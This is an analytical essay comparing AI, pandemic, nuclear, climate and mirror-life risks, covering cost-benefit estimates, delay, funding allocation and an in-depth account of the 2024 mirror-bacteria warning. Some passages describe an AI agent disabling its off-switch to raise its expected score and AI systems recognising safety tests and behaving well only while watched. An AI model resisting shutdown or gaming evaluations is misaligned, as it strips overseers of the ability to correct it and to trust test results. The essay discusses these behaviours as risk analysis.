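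Weitzman's theorem adds little to the debate on AI. He started from a measurable quantity, temperature, whose effects get steadily worse, whereas the AI outcomes that worry people most are closer to a single event that happens or doesn't. A 5% chance of losing everything is a very large expected loss whatever the shape of the tail. And if extinction counted as infinitely bad, any measure that reduced its probability at all would have infinite value, so we couldn't use the calculation to rank AI above asteroids. But his point about learning does apply to AI, because years of data from ordinary systems may reveal little about how a much more capable one would behave.

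### Whether to delay advanced AI

Delaying very advanced AI can lower its transition risk but prolongs exposure to state risks, so whether to delay depends on how large each effect is.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the benefit of delaying superintelligent AI with the other existential risks faced during the delay. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he calculates that nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural hazards together add 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. By these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

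That comparison leaves out engineered pandemics and other future technologies. McAleese discusses these separately as transition risks and accepts that they could change the answer. Ord's figures for them total about 8% over the century, or roughly 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. The following table includes them and uses a range of values for the risk from AI.

| Assumptions | AI risk removed by a year's research | Other risk added by a year's wait | Does delay lower the total? |
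|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate | 1 point | 0.003 points | Yes, easily |
| The same, with engineered pandemics and other technologies | 1 point | 0.09 points | Yes |
| AI risk starts at Ord's 10% and falls to zero over 50 years | 0.2 points | 0.09 points | Yes, but only just over twofold |
| Superforecasters' risks of catastrophe, with AI's falling to zero over 50 years | 0.04 points | 0.07 points | No |

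McAleese's conclusion still holds when the missing risks are included, and it would hold even if research were ten times less productive than he guesses. It fails with the superforecasters' probabilities, because someone who puts the AI risk at 2% has little to gain from reducing it slowly.

All four rows assume that safe advanced AI would remove the other dangers. Without that assumption, the answer in the last row would become yes. The rows also leave out the ordinary benefits of AI. Around 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths, the same expected number as from a 0.075-percentage-point chance of killing everyone alive. Someone who counts only present people should add these deaths to the harm from waiting, which would nearly double in the second and third rows.

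The value of a delay depends on how well people use the time, which is harder to show in a table. McAleese expects safety research to become more relevant as the systems under study more closely resemble the dangerous ones, so a delay shortly before those are built may be worth more than one now. But computers keep getting cheaper during a delay, which lets more groups build a dangerous system and makes competition among them harder to restrain.

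### How much rests on the distant future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) think advocates have weakened their case by resting it on future generations. An argument that gives overwhelming weight to the distant future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and no democratic government could act on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts what present citizens would pay for their own safety, already supports spending much more on prevention.

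A $400 billion programme that lowered the chance of everyone's death in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 American lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.3 trillion. The programme would break even if it lowered the chance by 0.012 percentage points.

A sceptic can still doubt that the programme would achieve so much. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 0.13% per decade, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove more than three-quarters of the risk. The programme would break even if it removed about a tenth, which is more plausible but still hard to demonstrate. A sceptic can also doubt that the $10 million figure applies. Economists derive it from the payment people accept for small risks to themselves, and a nation might value its own survival at more or less than the sum of those amounts.

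The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the argument that Shulman and Thornley avoid. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that a high level of existential risk can make reducing it less valuable. If humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and each century it survives has value v, the expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Removing a tenth of the risk in this century alone adds a tenth of one century's value, and the same is true if the risk is 1%. Preventing extinction this year doesn't secure a vast future if something else is likely to cause it soon afterwards.

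Defenders of astronomical value reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall. If the risk dropped to 0.01% per century after this one, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would add about 200 centuries' worth of expected value, 2,000 times as much as under constant risk. Thorstad argues that advocates need to give reasons to expect this drop, and that many simply assume it. McAleese's estimate also depends on the drop, because he expects safe superintelligence to eliminate all further risks. Thorstad's result doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's argument, since they don't count the distant future.

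### Who chooses the numbers

Cremer and Kemp object more fundamentally to using expected value when nobody knows the probabilities. Multiplying a guess by an enormous number can justify almost anything. They cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. No experiment could detect so small a reduction. They suggest giving no significant resources to dangers below some threshold of plausibility.

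Researchers who prioritize AI usually answer that its probability is well above any such threshold. Cremer and Kemp reply that this answer works only for someone who already trusts the estimates. They suspect that AI ranks highest partly because it is so speculative. Nobody can yet rule out the ways AI might kill everyone, so it is easy to tell a complete story, whereas data limit what people can say about climate change.

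Cremer and Kemp also ask who decides how to manage dangers that threaten everyone. The recommendations come from a small group of researchers, mostly at elite universities and funded by very wealthy donors. Many hold uncommon views, for instance that failing to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes this will hesitate to recommend stopping a technology. *Democratising Risk* (2024), a later version of their essay, warns of "response risk", the danger that the remedies do net harm, and calls for more democratic judgement.

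Part of this objection can be answered. Any division of money implies some view of the risks, even if officials refuse to calculate one, and the figures for present lives suggest that one can favour more work on AI without any belief about the distant future. But the complaint about who decides still holds, because AI researchers have no special authority to choose whether to count future people or how much to pay for safety. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could make those choices while specialists supply the probabilities, and officials could then publish how the ranking changes under each group's answers.

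### The case that extreme warming is under-studied

Kemp also led a group of climate and risk researchers who argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that science has neglected the worst climate outcomes. They found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote far less about warming of 3°C or more than its likelihood justifies. In one scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, around two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. The paper called for more research on how such heat could lead to famine, conflict and failing states, and on how these could combine.

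Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks, and that many studies already rely on now-implausible emissions scenarios. The two positions are partly compatible, since researchers may have run too many simulations of improbably high emissions and still know too little about how societies would cope with 3°C or 4°C of warming.

*The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, found that the number of documents mentioning global catastrophic or existential risk grew from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the strongest emphasis, with climate change a close second. In 2020 publications on pandemics rose while the total fell, which suggests that researchers follow events as well as probabilities. These counts measure attention, and one paper may cost a hundred times as much as another,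 so they don't settle how to divide effort among the four risks.

The allocation formula implies that the neglected part of a well-funded problem can be a good investment. If research on extreme warming received $100 million a year, an extra $1 million would be a 1% increase. Even if this research were a hundred times less tractable than climate spending in the earlier example, the extra money would reduce existential risk by ten in a billion on Ord's figures. That is 200 times the reduction from climate spending as a whole, and within a factor of three of the 25 in a billion for nuclear war. Climate change can therefore rank last as a category and still contain projects that should be funded before some work on the other risks.

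### A portfolio or a single priority

A donor with $1 million should usually give all of it to the best option. A sum that small barely changes the returns to further funding, so the option that was best for the first dollar is still best for the last. Specialising also saves the donor the effort of understanding four fields. Martin and Pindyck find that a sufficiently risk-averse society should avert exactly one catastrophe, but their result applies to projects that take a noticeable share of everyone's income.

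A government or a very large foundation, however, spends enough to reduce its own returns. If it moved billions into AI safety, the easy projects would run out and nuclear or pandemic work would become the better choice. It should keep moving money until an extra dollar does the same amount of good in each area. Applying this rule to the $24.5 billion that the example assigns to AI, pandemics and nuclear war, with the same tractability as before, gives the following division.

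| Risk | Now | With Ord's figures | With the superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.5 billion | $16 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Pandemics | $20 billion | $8.2 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Nuclear war | $4 billion | $0.3 billion | $12.1 billion |

Governments shouldn't copy these figures, because pandemic money also pays for clinics and laboratories that treat ordinary diseases, and AI safety couldn't absorb a tenfold funding increase in one year without wasting much of it. New money would be better than cuts to existing programs. Some measures, such as food reserves, protect against several risks at once, and Martin and Pindyck's method can treat each one as a single project with a combined benefit.

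The two divisions differ on nuclear war by a factor of about 40, but both increase AI spending at least elevenfold. A government that can't decide which forecasters to believe could raise AI safety spending towards $5 billion over several years, keep its nuclear programmes at their present size, and fund research that might narrow the forecasters' disagreement before moving any more money.

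## Testing whether an argument about AI holds for nuclear, pandemic or climate risk

Funders who move from one risk to another often bring their arguments with them. A foundation that has spent years on AI may assume that the reasoning it trusts there also applies to pandemics or climate change. Sometimes it does, but the older fields have decades of experience that people can use to check an argument before they act on it.

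### The four-step test

1. State the argument's premises, including the ones its supporters usually leave unsaid.
2. Check whether each premise is true in the new domain.
3. Work out what people there would do if they followed the argument.
4. Compare that with what has happened in the domain.

For example, people who worry about released AI models often argue that anyone with one copy can make more, so everything depends on preventing the first release. The stated premise is that copying is easy and needs nothing scarce. This is false for uranium, so the test ends at step 2 for nuclear weapons. It is true for a virus, and health officials who followed the argument would put nearly all their effort into preventing the first infection. But in 2003 they stopped SARS by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, after it had infected about 8,100 people. The argument also assumes, without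 stating it, that nobody can stop the copies once they are spreading, which is false for some viruses.

Step 4 is difficult when the catastrophe has never happened. Smaller accidents and related cases then have to substitute for it, and people will disagree about how closely they resemble it.

The table gives the verdicts for five arguments that are common in discussions of AI.

| Argument | Nuclear | Pandemic | Climate |
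|---|---|---|---|
| Capable goal-directed systems seek resources and resist correction | Loosely true of states, not of warheads | False for pathogens | False for the atmosphere, loosely true of companies |
| There is only one chance to get it right | True of all-out war, but preventing it takes many decisions | True only of organisms that spread by themselves | False for gradual warming, partly true of solar geoengineering |
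| Act before harm is demonstrated | Holds for cheap precautions, not for preventive war | Holds when early action is cheap or reversible | Out of date for warming, since the harm is already visible |
| Passing a test doesn't show safety if the tested party recognises the test | Holds for states under inspection | False for pathogens, true of governments hiding outbreaks | True of manufacturers, false for the atmosphere |
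| Some technologies make civilisation fragile by default | Weak, because bombs are hard to make | Strongest here, for engineered pathogens | Weak, because new technology also reduces the danger |

### Seeking resources and resisting correction

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the first argument in 2008, and Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so systems with very different final goals would tend to share the intermediate goals of gaining resources and staying switched on.

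Suppose an AI agent scores 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 8. If the effort of disabling the switch deducts one point, disabling it raises the expected score to 9, so an agent that only maximises its score will do it. If the effort deducts three points, the agent will leave the switch alone. The argument therefore predicts a tendency, which designers can strengthen or weaken.

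The argument that an AI system would resist correction assumes that the system pursues a goal over time, can foresee that correction would interfere with that goal, and can act to prevent it. People who see AI as a normal technology mainly doubt the first premise, at least for present systems.

The second premise doesn't hold for pathogens. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the drug kills the susceptible ones and the resistant ones multiply. This looks like resisting correction, but it takes no foresight. The WHO announces the strains for each season's influenza vaccine months in advance, and the virus can't use the information. Doctors can also exploit viruses' lack of foresight by combining drugs. If one virus particle in 100,000 resists any given drug, and resistance to each of three drugs is independent, only one in a million billion resists all three.

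An argument that depends on an AI working around attempts to stop it doesn't hold for climate risk, because the atmosphere has no goals. Thawing permafrost releases greenhouse gases that cause more warming, and this feedback can look like resistance, but climate models suggest that temperatures would roughly level off if people stopped adding carbon dioxide.

Companies and governments have goals and foresight, and they often resist limits. Fossil fuel companies have lobbied against climate laws, and governments have hidden weapons programmes. The analogy with AI is a useful warning to expect such resistance, but it is misleading if it suggests that resistance is inevitable, because these organisations consist of people who disagree with each other, change their minds and can go to prison. An agent that sought only resources would have had little reason to disarm, but the world's nuclear arsenals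 have shrunk by more than 80% since their peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and South Africa gave up its bombs altogether.

### Only one chance to get it right

Engineers usually improve a technology by watching it fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has long argued that this won't work for AI much more capable than people, because the first serious failure would leave nobody able to fix it. The argument also assumes that earlier tests are too different from real use to reveal the fault. If both premises are true, developers shouldn't proceed until they have very strong reasons to expect success on the first attempt.

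Nuclear history contains one clear case of a risk that couldn't be tested safely. Before the first bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. They could trust the answer because they understood the relevant physics. No comparable theory exists for the behaviour of advanced AI.

All-out nuclear war also meets the first premise, since few governments would be able to learn from it. But leaders have to prevent war every year rather than in a single attempt, and they have been able to learn from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. Planners who waited for one decisive moment would neglect the routine work on warning systems and communications.

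Whether researchers get another chance after releasing an engineered organism depends on whether it can sustain itself. Suppose someone releases 1,000 microbes, and each leaves an average of 0.9 surviving descendants. The population dies out after about 10,000 microbes in total. If each leaves 1.1, the population is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 generations. Researchers can study the failure and try again in the first case, but they may have had their only chance in the second. Something similar happened in Australia in 1995, when a virus that kills rabbits escaped from a trial on an island and spread across much of the mainland, and nobody could have recalled it. The virus was a natural one, and the government had wanted to use it against rabbits anyway.

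Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. According to United Nations University, a UN brief covers both its cooling potential and its "profound environmental, governance and ethical risks". A small trial wouldn't be a one-chance event, because the particles fall out within a year or two. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the world by about 0.5°C, but the effect had largely gone a few years later. In 2024 Harvard researchers abandoned a planned experiment that would have released at most a couple of kilograms of material. Opponents could reasonably fear where such research might lead, but they had no good reason to fear irreversible damage from the experiment itself.

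The one-chance argument gets stronger as the world depends more on the particles. Suppose they were offsetting 1.5°C of warming when a war stopped the flights. If that warming returned within ten years, temperatures would rise about six times as fast as they do now. The decision that needs extreme care is therefore whether to let the offset warming build up, and governments might make it gradually without noticing.

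Neither premise holds for gradual warming. The harm arrives in increments, people can observe it, and governments can change their policies. Parts of the climate system are exceptions. A UN brief summarised by the Social Science Research Council describes growing evidence that ice sheets, coral reefs, ocean currents and the Amazon may be approaching tipping points. A collapsed ice sheet won't regrow on any timescale that matters to governments. But these systems have different thresholds, so the others are still worth protecting after one passes its threshold.

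Treating climate change as an all-or-nothing test would be expensive. Suppose 1°C of warming costs 1% of world income each year and damage rises with the square of the temperature. Cutting warming from 1.5°C to 1.4°C would then save 0.29% of world income a year, while cutting it from 2.8°C to 2.7°C would save 0.55%, nearly twice as much. Someone who thought it was too late to act after 1.5°C would see no value in the second cut. This matters now because the draft text at COP31 already accepted that temperatures would pass 1.5°C. Any money that people withhold from emission cuts because they believe it is too late would have prevented more damage than the same money spent before the target was missed.

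### Acting before harm is demonstrated

Advocates of AI regulation often say that society can't wait for proof of harm, because the proof might be the catastrophe itself. The argument depends on four premises: the harm would be very hard to reverse, it has a credible mechanism, the burden of early action is small compared with the expected harm, and the action would actually reduce the risk. People tend to emphasise the first two and skip the last two.

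The other two have caused most of the problems in practice. In 1976, American officials feared an influenza pandemic after an outbreak at an army base, and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came. The vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, or roughly one per 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus began to spread, which would have kept most of the benefit of acting early and avoided most of the harm.

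The American government used the same argument to justify invading Iraq in 2003. It said it couldn't wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons programmes, but after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The argument was a reasonable basis for more inspections, which were cheap and could be stopped at any time, but a poor basis for a war.

For climate change, the argument is outdated. It was important around 1990, when the warming signal was still hard to separate from natural variation. Someone who uses it today implies that the harm is still speculative, and so concedes a point scientists have already established.

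### Mirror life and the 2024 warning

Mirror bacteria, a recent case from biology, meet the premises unusually well. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

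In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. Some of the group had previously hoped to make them, and most were at first sceptical of the danger. Their reasoning has several steps:

- **Mirror bacteria could feed themselves.** Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and these exist in many natural environments and inside animals.
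- **Immune systems might miss them.** Immune defences recognise molecules partly by shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally prepares proteins for immune recognition, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies.
- **They could therefore infect many species.** Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. It might fail to clear mirror ones.
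- **Little would eat them.** The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators and natural antibiotics might not work.
- **Nobody could remove them.** Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but no one could treat every forest, field and ocean.

The scientists also considered whether laboratories could create mirror bacteria safely, for instance by making them depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and using several such dependencies would only make that less likely. A bigger problem is that someone else could deliberately remove the safeguard. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that this would take only moderate training in molecular biology once any mirror bacterium existed.

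The benefits of mirror bacteria appear small. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without living mirror cells. This makes the third premise easy to satisfy. Suppose giving up mirror bacteria cost $10 billion in lost benefits and a release would do $100 trillion of damage. A ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a release by more than 0.01 percentage points. If giving up a technology cost $10 trillion instead, as a long halt to advanced AI might, a ban would have to lower the chance of the same damage by more than 10 percentage points.

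Adamala and colleagues propose fairly narrow restrictions. They want no research aimed at creating mirror organisms, no funding for it, and no production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of some mirror building blocks, but recommend no new limits on ordinary research into mirror drugs.

### What researchers and funders did

In 2019, two public American grants worth nearly $4 million in total supported work to design and build synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The two signatories in Think Global Health said that, as far as their group knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had since stopped. After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe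 risks".

In November 2025, Renaissance Philanthropy publicly refused to fund work towards mirror organisms. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several other American funders took similar positions, while the British funding agency UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but the major scientific bodies had not imposed one by February 2026.

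Governments have done less than scientists. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found in July that governments hadn't yet set out any policy response. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a working group to recommend policies. A voluntary halt may be enough while the work is difficult and unprofitable, but it wouldn't bind a newcomer who disagreed.

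Some complain that a few donors set the agenda for existential risk, so it also matters who started the inquiry. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, says that someone at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy suggested the topic, and that Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work in 2019. Zimmer (2024), in The New York Times, reports that Esvelt took his concern to the funder. In either case, the warning gained credibility because people backed it even though they were giving up their own research goal.

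### The objections to the warning

The most detailed objection comes from Zhu (2025), a biologist in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. He accepts that some mirror organisms might be harmful but thinks limits on basic research are premature. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and is still years from finishing. Nobody has even assembled a normal self-replicating cell from its parts.

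He also questions the biology. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more than that of proteins, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, expects mirror organisms to compete poorly with natural ones. He compares imposing restrictions now to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime.

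These are good reasons to doubt that a release would be as bad as the warning suggests. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) also said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. Some of it would be easy to get. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by Ireland, wants laboratories to check whether immune systems recognise mirror components, which they could do without building a mirror bacterium. Computer simulations already suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

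That mirror life is hard to make is a weaker objection, because it concerns when mirror life might arrive. One scientist told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that the threat deserved no concern because nobody had come close to making it. But because mirror life is still so far off, few careers or companies depend on mirror bacteria, so a ban today would disrupt little.

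Zhu would use adaptive governance, updating the rules as knowledge grows. His proposed checkpoint is the first normal self-replicating cell built from biological parts, because a mirror version would be much harder to build and governments would still have time to act. This works only if the gap between the two cells is longer than governments need to agree on rules. Ten years would probably be enough but three would not, since talks on the WHO Pandemic Agreement began in late 2021 and its annex is still unfinished.

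Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject adaptive governance because they expect few reliable warning signs, and because it might already be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeds. Their objection is strong if governments plan to wait for harm, but weaker against Zhu's checkpoint, which comes before any mirror organism exists. Governments could combine the two approaches by banning the creation of mirror life now and using checkpoints to decide which earlier steps to allow.

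The hardest of those steps is the mirror ribosome. Zhu says it could greatly speed up drug discovery. Ellington, despite his doubts about a ban, suggested at the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line because it could help a system copy itself. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the science diplomacy foundation GESDA, prefers clear, narrow red lines to broad global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A ban on building mirror organisms would be such a line, and people who disagree about ribosomes can still support it.

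### The comparison with Asilomar

The 2025 statement came from a meeting that commemorated the 1975 Asilomar conference. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues had asked scientists to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its risk. They wanted laboratories to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab, and they postponed the most dangerous experiments. American guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

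Zhu is right that it would have been premature to ban gene cloning long before it produced insulin, but the Asilomar conference didn't ban it. The pause in research lasted about seven months, and American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. The episode is better evidence for a short, specific and reversible restriction than for no restriction.

Mirror life is easier to manage than the Asilomar case in some ways and harder in others. In 1975 the experiments were already possible and many researchers were impatient to do them, so a permanent ban would have held back a lot of research and been hard to maintain. Mirror bacteria are years away and offer little that chemists can't get by other means. But scientists at Asilomar could allow the work and learn from it because they trusted containment. The signatories of the 2024 warning don't trust it, so they can't use the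 same gradual approach to find out whether they were too cautious. The organisers of Asilomar also set aside deliberate misuse, which is central to the worry about mirror life.

The Asilomar example therefore applies best to risks where a small failure does not grow into a large one. A failure may stay small when a developer tests an AI model on isolated computers, but it may not when a developer releases the weights of a highly capable model.

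### Secrecy in outbreak science

AI developers keep the weights of their most capable models secret, and some also withhold dangerous findings. Keeping information secret can make sense if publishing it would help attackers more than defenders and attackers couldn't easily get it elsewhere. Someone might want to apply the same rule to information about dangerous pathogens.

For a virus that is already spreading, both premises are usually false. Attackers gain little from its genetic sequence because they could collect the virus itself. Defenders need the sequence to design tests and vaccines. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the Covid-19 virus more than a week before one team published the sequence in January 2020. The drug company Moderna and its American government partners settled on a vaccine design two days after publication.

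Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented about 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in their first year. At that average rate, each week of delay would lead to about 277,000 more deaths. The toll from a week's delay in January 2020 is uncertain, because other things also held up the vaccines, but secrecy would make sense only if that toll were far smaller than 277,000. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Statement of the Scientific Advisory Board on Open Science* (2025) lists pandemic response among the problems that shared science helps to address.

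Some biological information does deserve protection, such as a tested method for making a virus spread more easily, but even then secrecy has drawbacks. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that George Church, a geneticist who signed the warning on mirror life, has said a mischievous person could already start from published work. Kalra and colleagues nevertheless call secrecy about mirror life "infeasible and destabilizing". Hidden research would make rival governments suspect a weapons programme and perhaps start their own. For the same reason, Adamala and colleagues want any work on countermeasures to be open and international.

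### When the tested party recognises the test

A dangerous AI system that recognises a safety test can behave well until the test is over. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines AI deception as misleading people or other agents about what a system knows, intends or can do. According to SSRC's summary of the board's brief, such behaviour has already appeared in widely used systems.

A test that catches 90% of dangerous systems would catch only 45% if half of them recognised it. If 10% of all systems are dangerous and safe ones always pass, a system that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous when none recognise the test and nearly 6% when half of the dangerous ones do. Four more tests of the same kind would lower the 6% only to about 5%, because the same systems would recognise every test.

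The argument applies only if the tested party can tell tests from ordinary use, can change its behaviour accordingly, and has a reason to do so. Volkswagen met all three conditions when it programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and switch on their full pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. The European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory tests.

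This remedy is only partly available for AI. A car that pollutes during a road test does a little harm, and engineers can then recall it. Watching an AI system in real use is just as informative, but serious harm might be the first sign of a problem. In the Volkswagen case, the culprits left records and could face trial, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

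Arms inspectors, like emissions testers, can be deceived by those they inspect. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while trucks carried uranium enrichment equipment away from inspectors. Short notice, random visits and satellite images reduce the time available to hide evidence. These measures transfer well to AI developers, who could otherwise hide problems before an audit, but less well to a model that can recognise a test from its content, however short the notice.

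A virus can't recognise a test. A vaccine trial may still mislead, say if the volunteers are healthier than the public, but repeating it with different people will help. Governments, however, can prepare for an inspection. During the SARS outbreak in 2003, doctors reported that hospitals in Beijing had moved patients into ambulances and a hotel before WHO experts visited. Health agencies should therefore be as suspicious of a government's reassuring inspection results as arms inspectors would be, but should assess laboratory results about the virus as they would any other scientific evidence.

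The same split applies to the climate. A country can underreport its emissions or close a dirty factory on inspection day, but scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air regardless of what any country reports. If the reported totals don't match the measurements, they know something is wrong before they know who is responsible.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that governments can't reliably prevent crimes, that no global authority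 can solve problems between states, and that some people will always want to do terrible things.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes several kinds of vulnerability. One is a weapon so easy to make that a few individuals could destroy cities. In another, powerful states have a strong incentive to strike first. In a third, many people each have a small incentive to do something that is ruinous when they all do it.

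Nuclear weapons would have been an example of the first kind if anyone could have made a bomb from sand and a microwave oven. Cities might then not have survived the twentieth century, but bombs need rare material and a large industry. First-strike incentives are a closer match, although no nuclear war has happened in 81 years. This record shows that the world has coped with one very dangerous invention under the default condition for longer than many people expected, but it doesn't disprove the hypothesis.

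The argument fits engineered pathogens best, because the number of people who could make one may grow. If 10,000 people had the ability and one in a million of them would use it each year, the annual chance of an attack would be about 1%. If a million people had it, the chance would be about 63%. But instructions alone don't give someone the ability. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed in its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons and killed people with nerve gas instead.

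Climate change resembles the third kind of vulnerability, since billions of people gain a little from burning fuel. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer posed a similar problem. Governments acted late, as the article in Think Global Health points out, but in 1987 they agreed to restrict the chemicals. Industry developed substitutes, and the ozone layer is recovering without a world government. Inventions such as cheap solar panels can also make the world less vulnerable, and counting only black balls would leave them out.

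Bostrom considers very strong global governance and constant surveillance as possible remedies, though he recognises their dangers. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation from 5% to 1% but created a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship. The total risk would rise to about 6%. Cremer and Kemp criticise existential risk research more generally for apparently assuming technological determinism, the belief that technology will develop regardless of what people choose. If they are right, people can choose not to develop some technologies.

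Mirror life provides some evidence for both sides. According to Noema, the technical report behind the 2024 warning concluded that well-intentioned research would probably have led to mirror life if nobody had raised serious concerns, much as Bostrom would predict. Once concerns were raised, however, the researchers known to be working towards it stopped, without surveillance or a global authority. But the work they gave up was difficult and promised little profit. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the UN board, which expects continued progress to reduce the cost and widen "the range of actors who might attempt" it, so voluntary restraint will be harder to maintain later.
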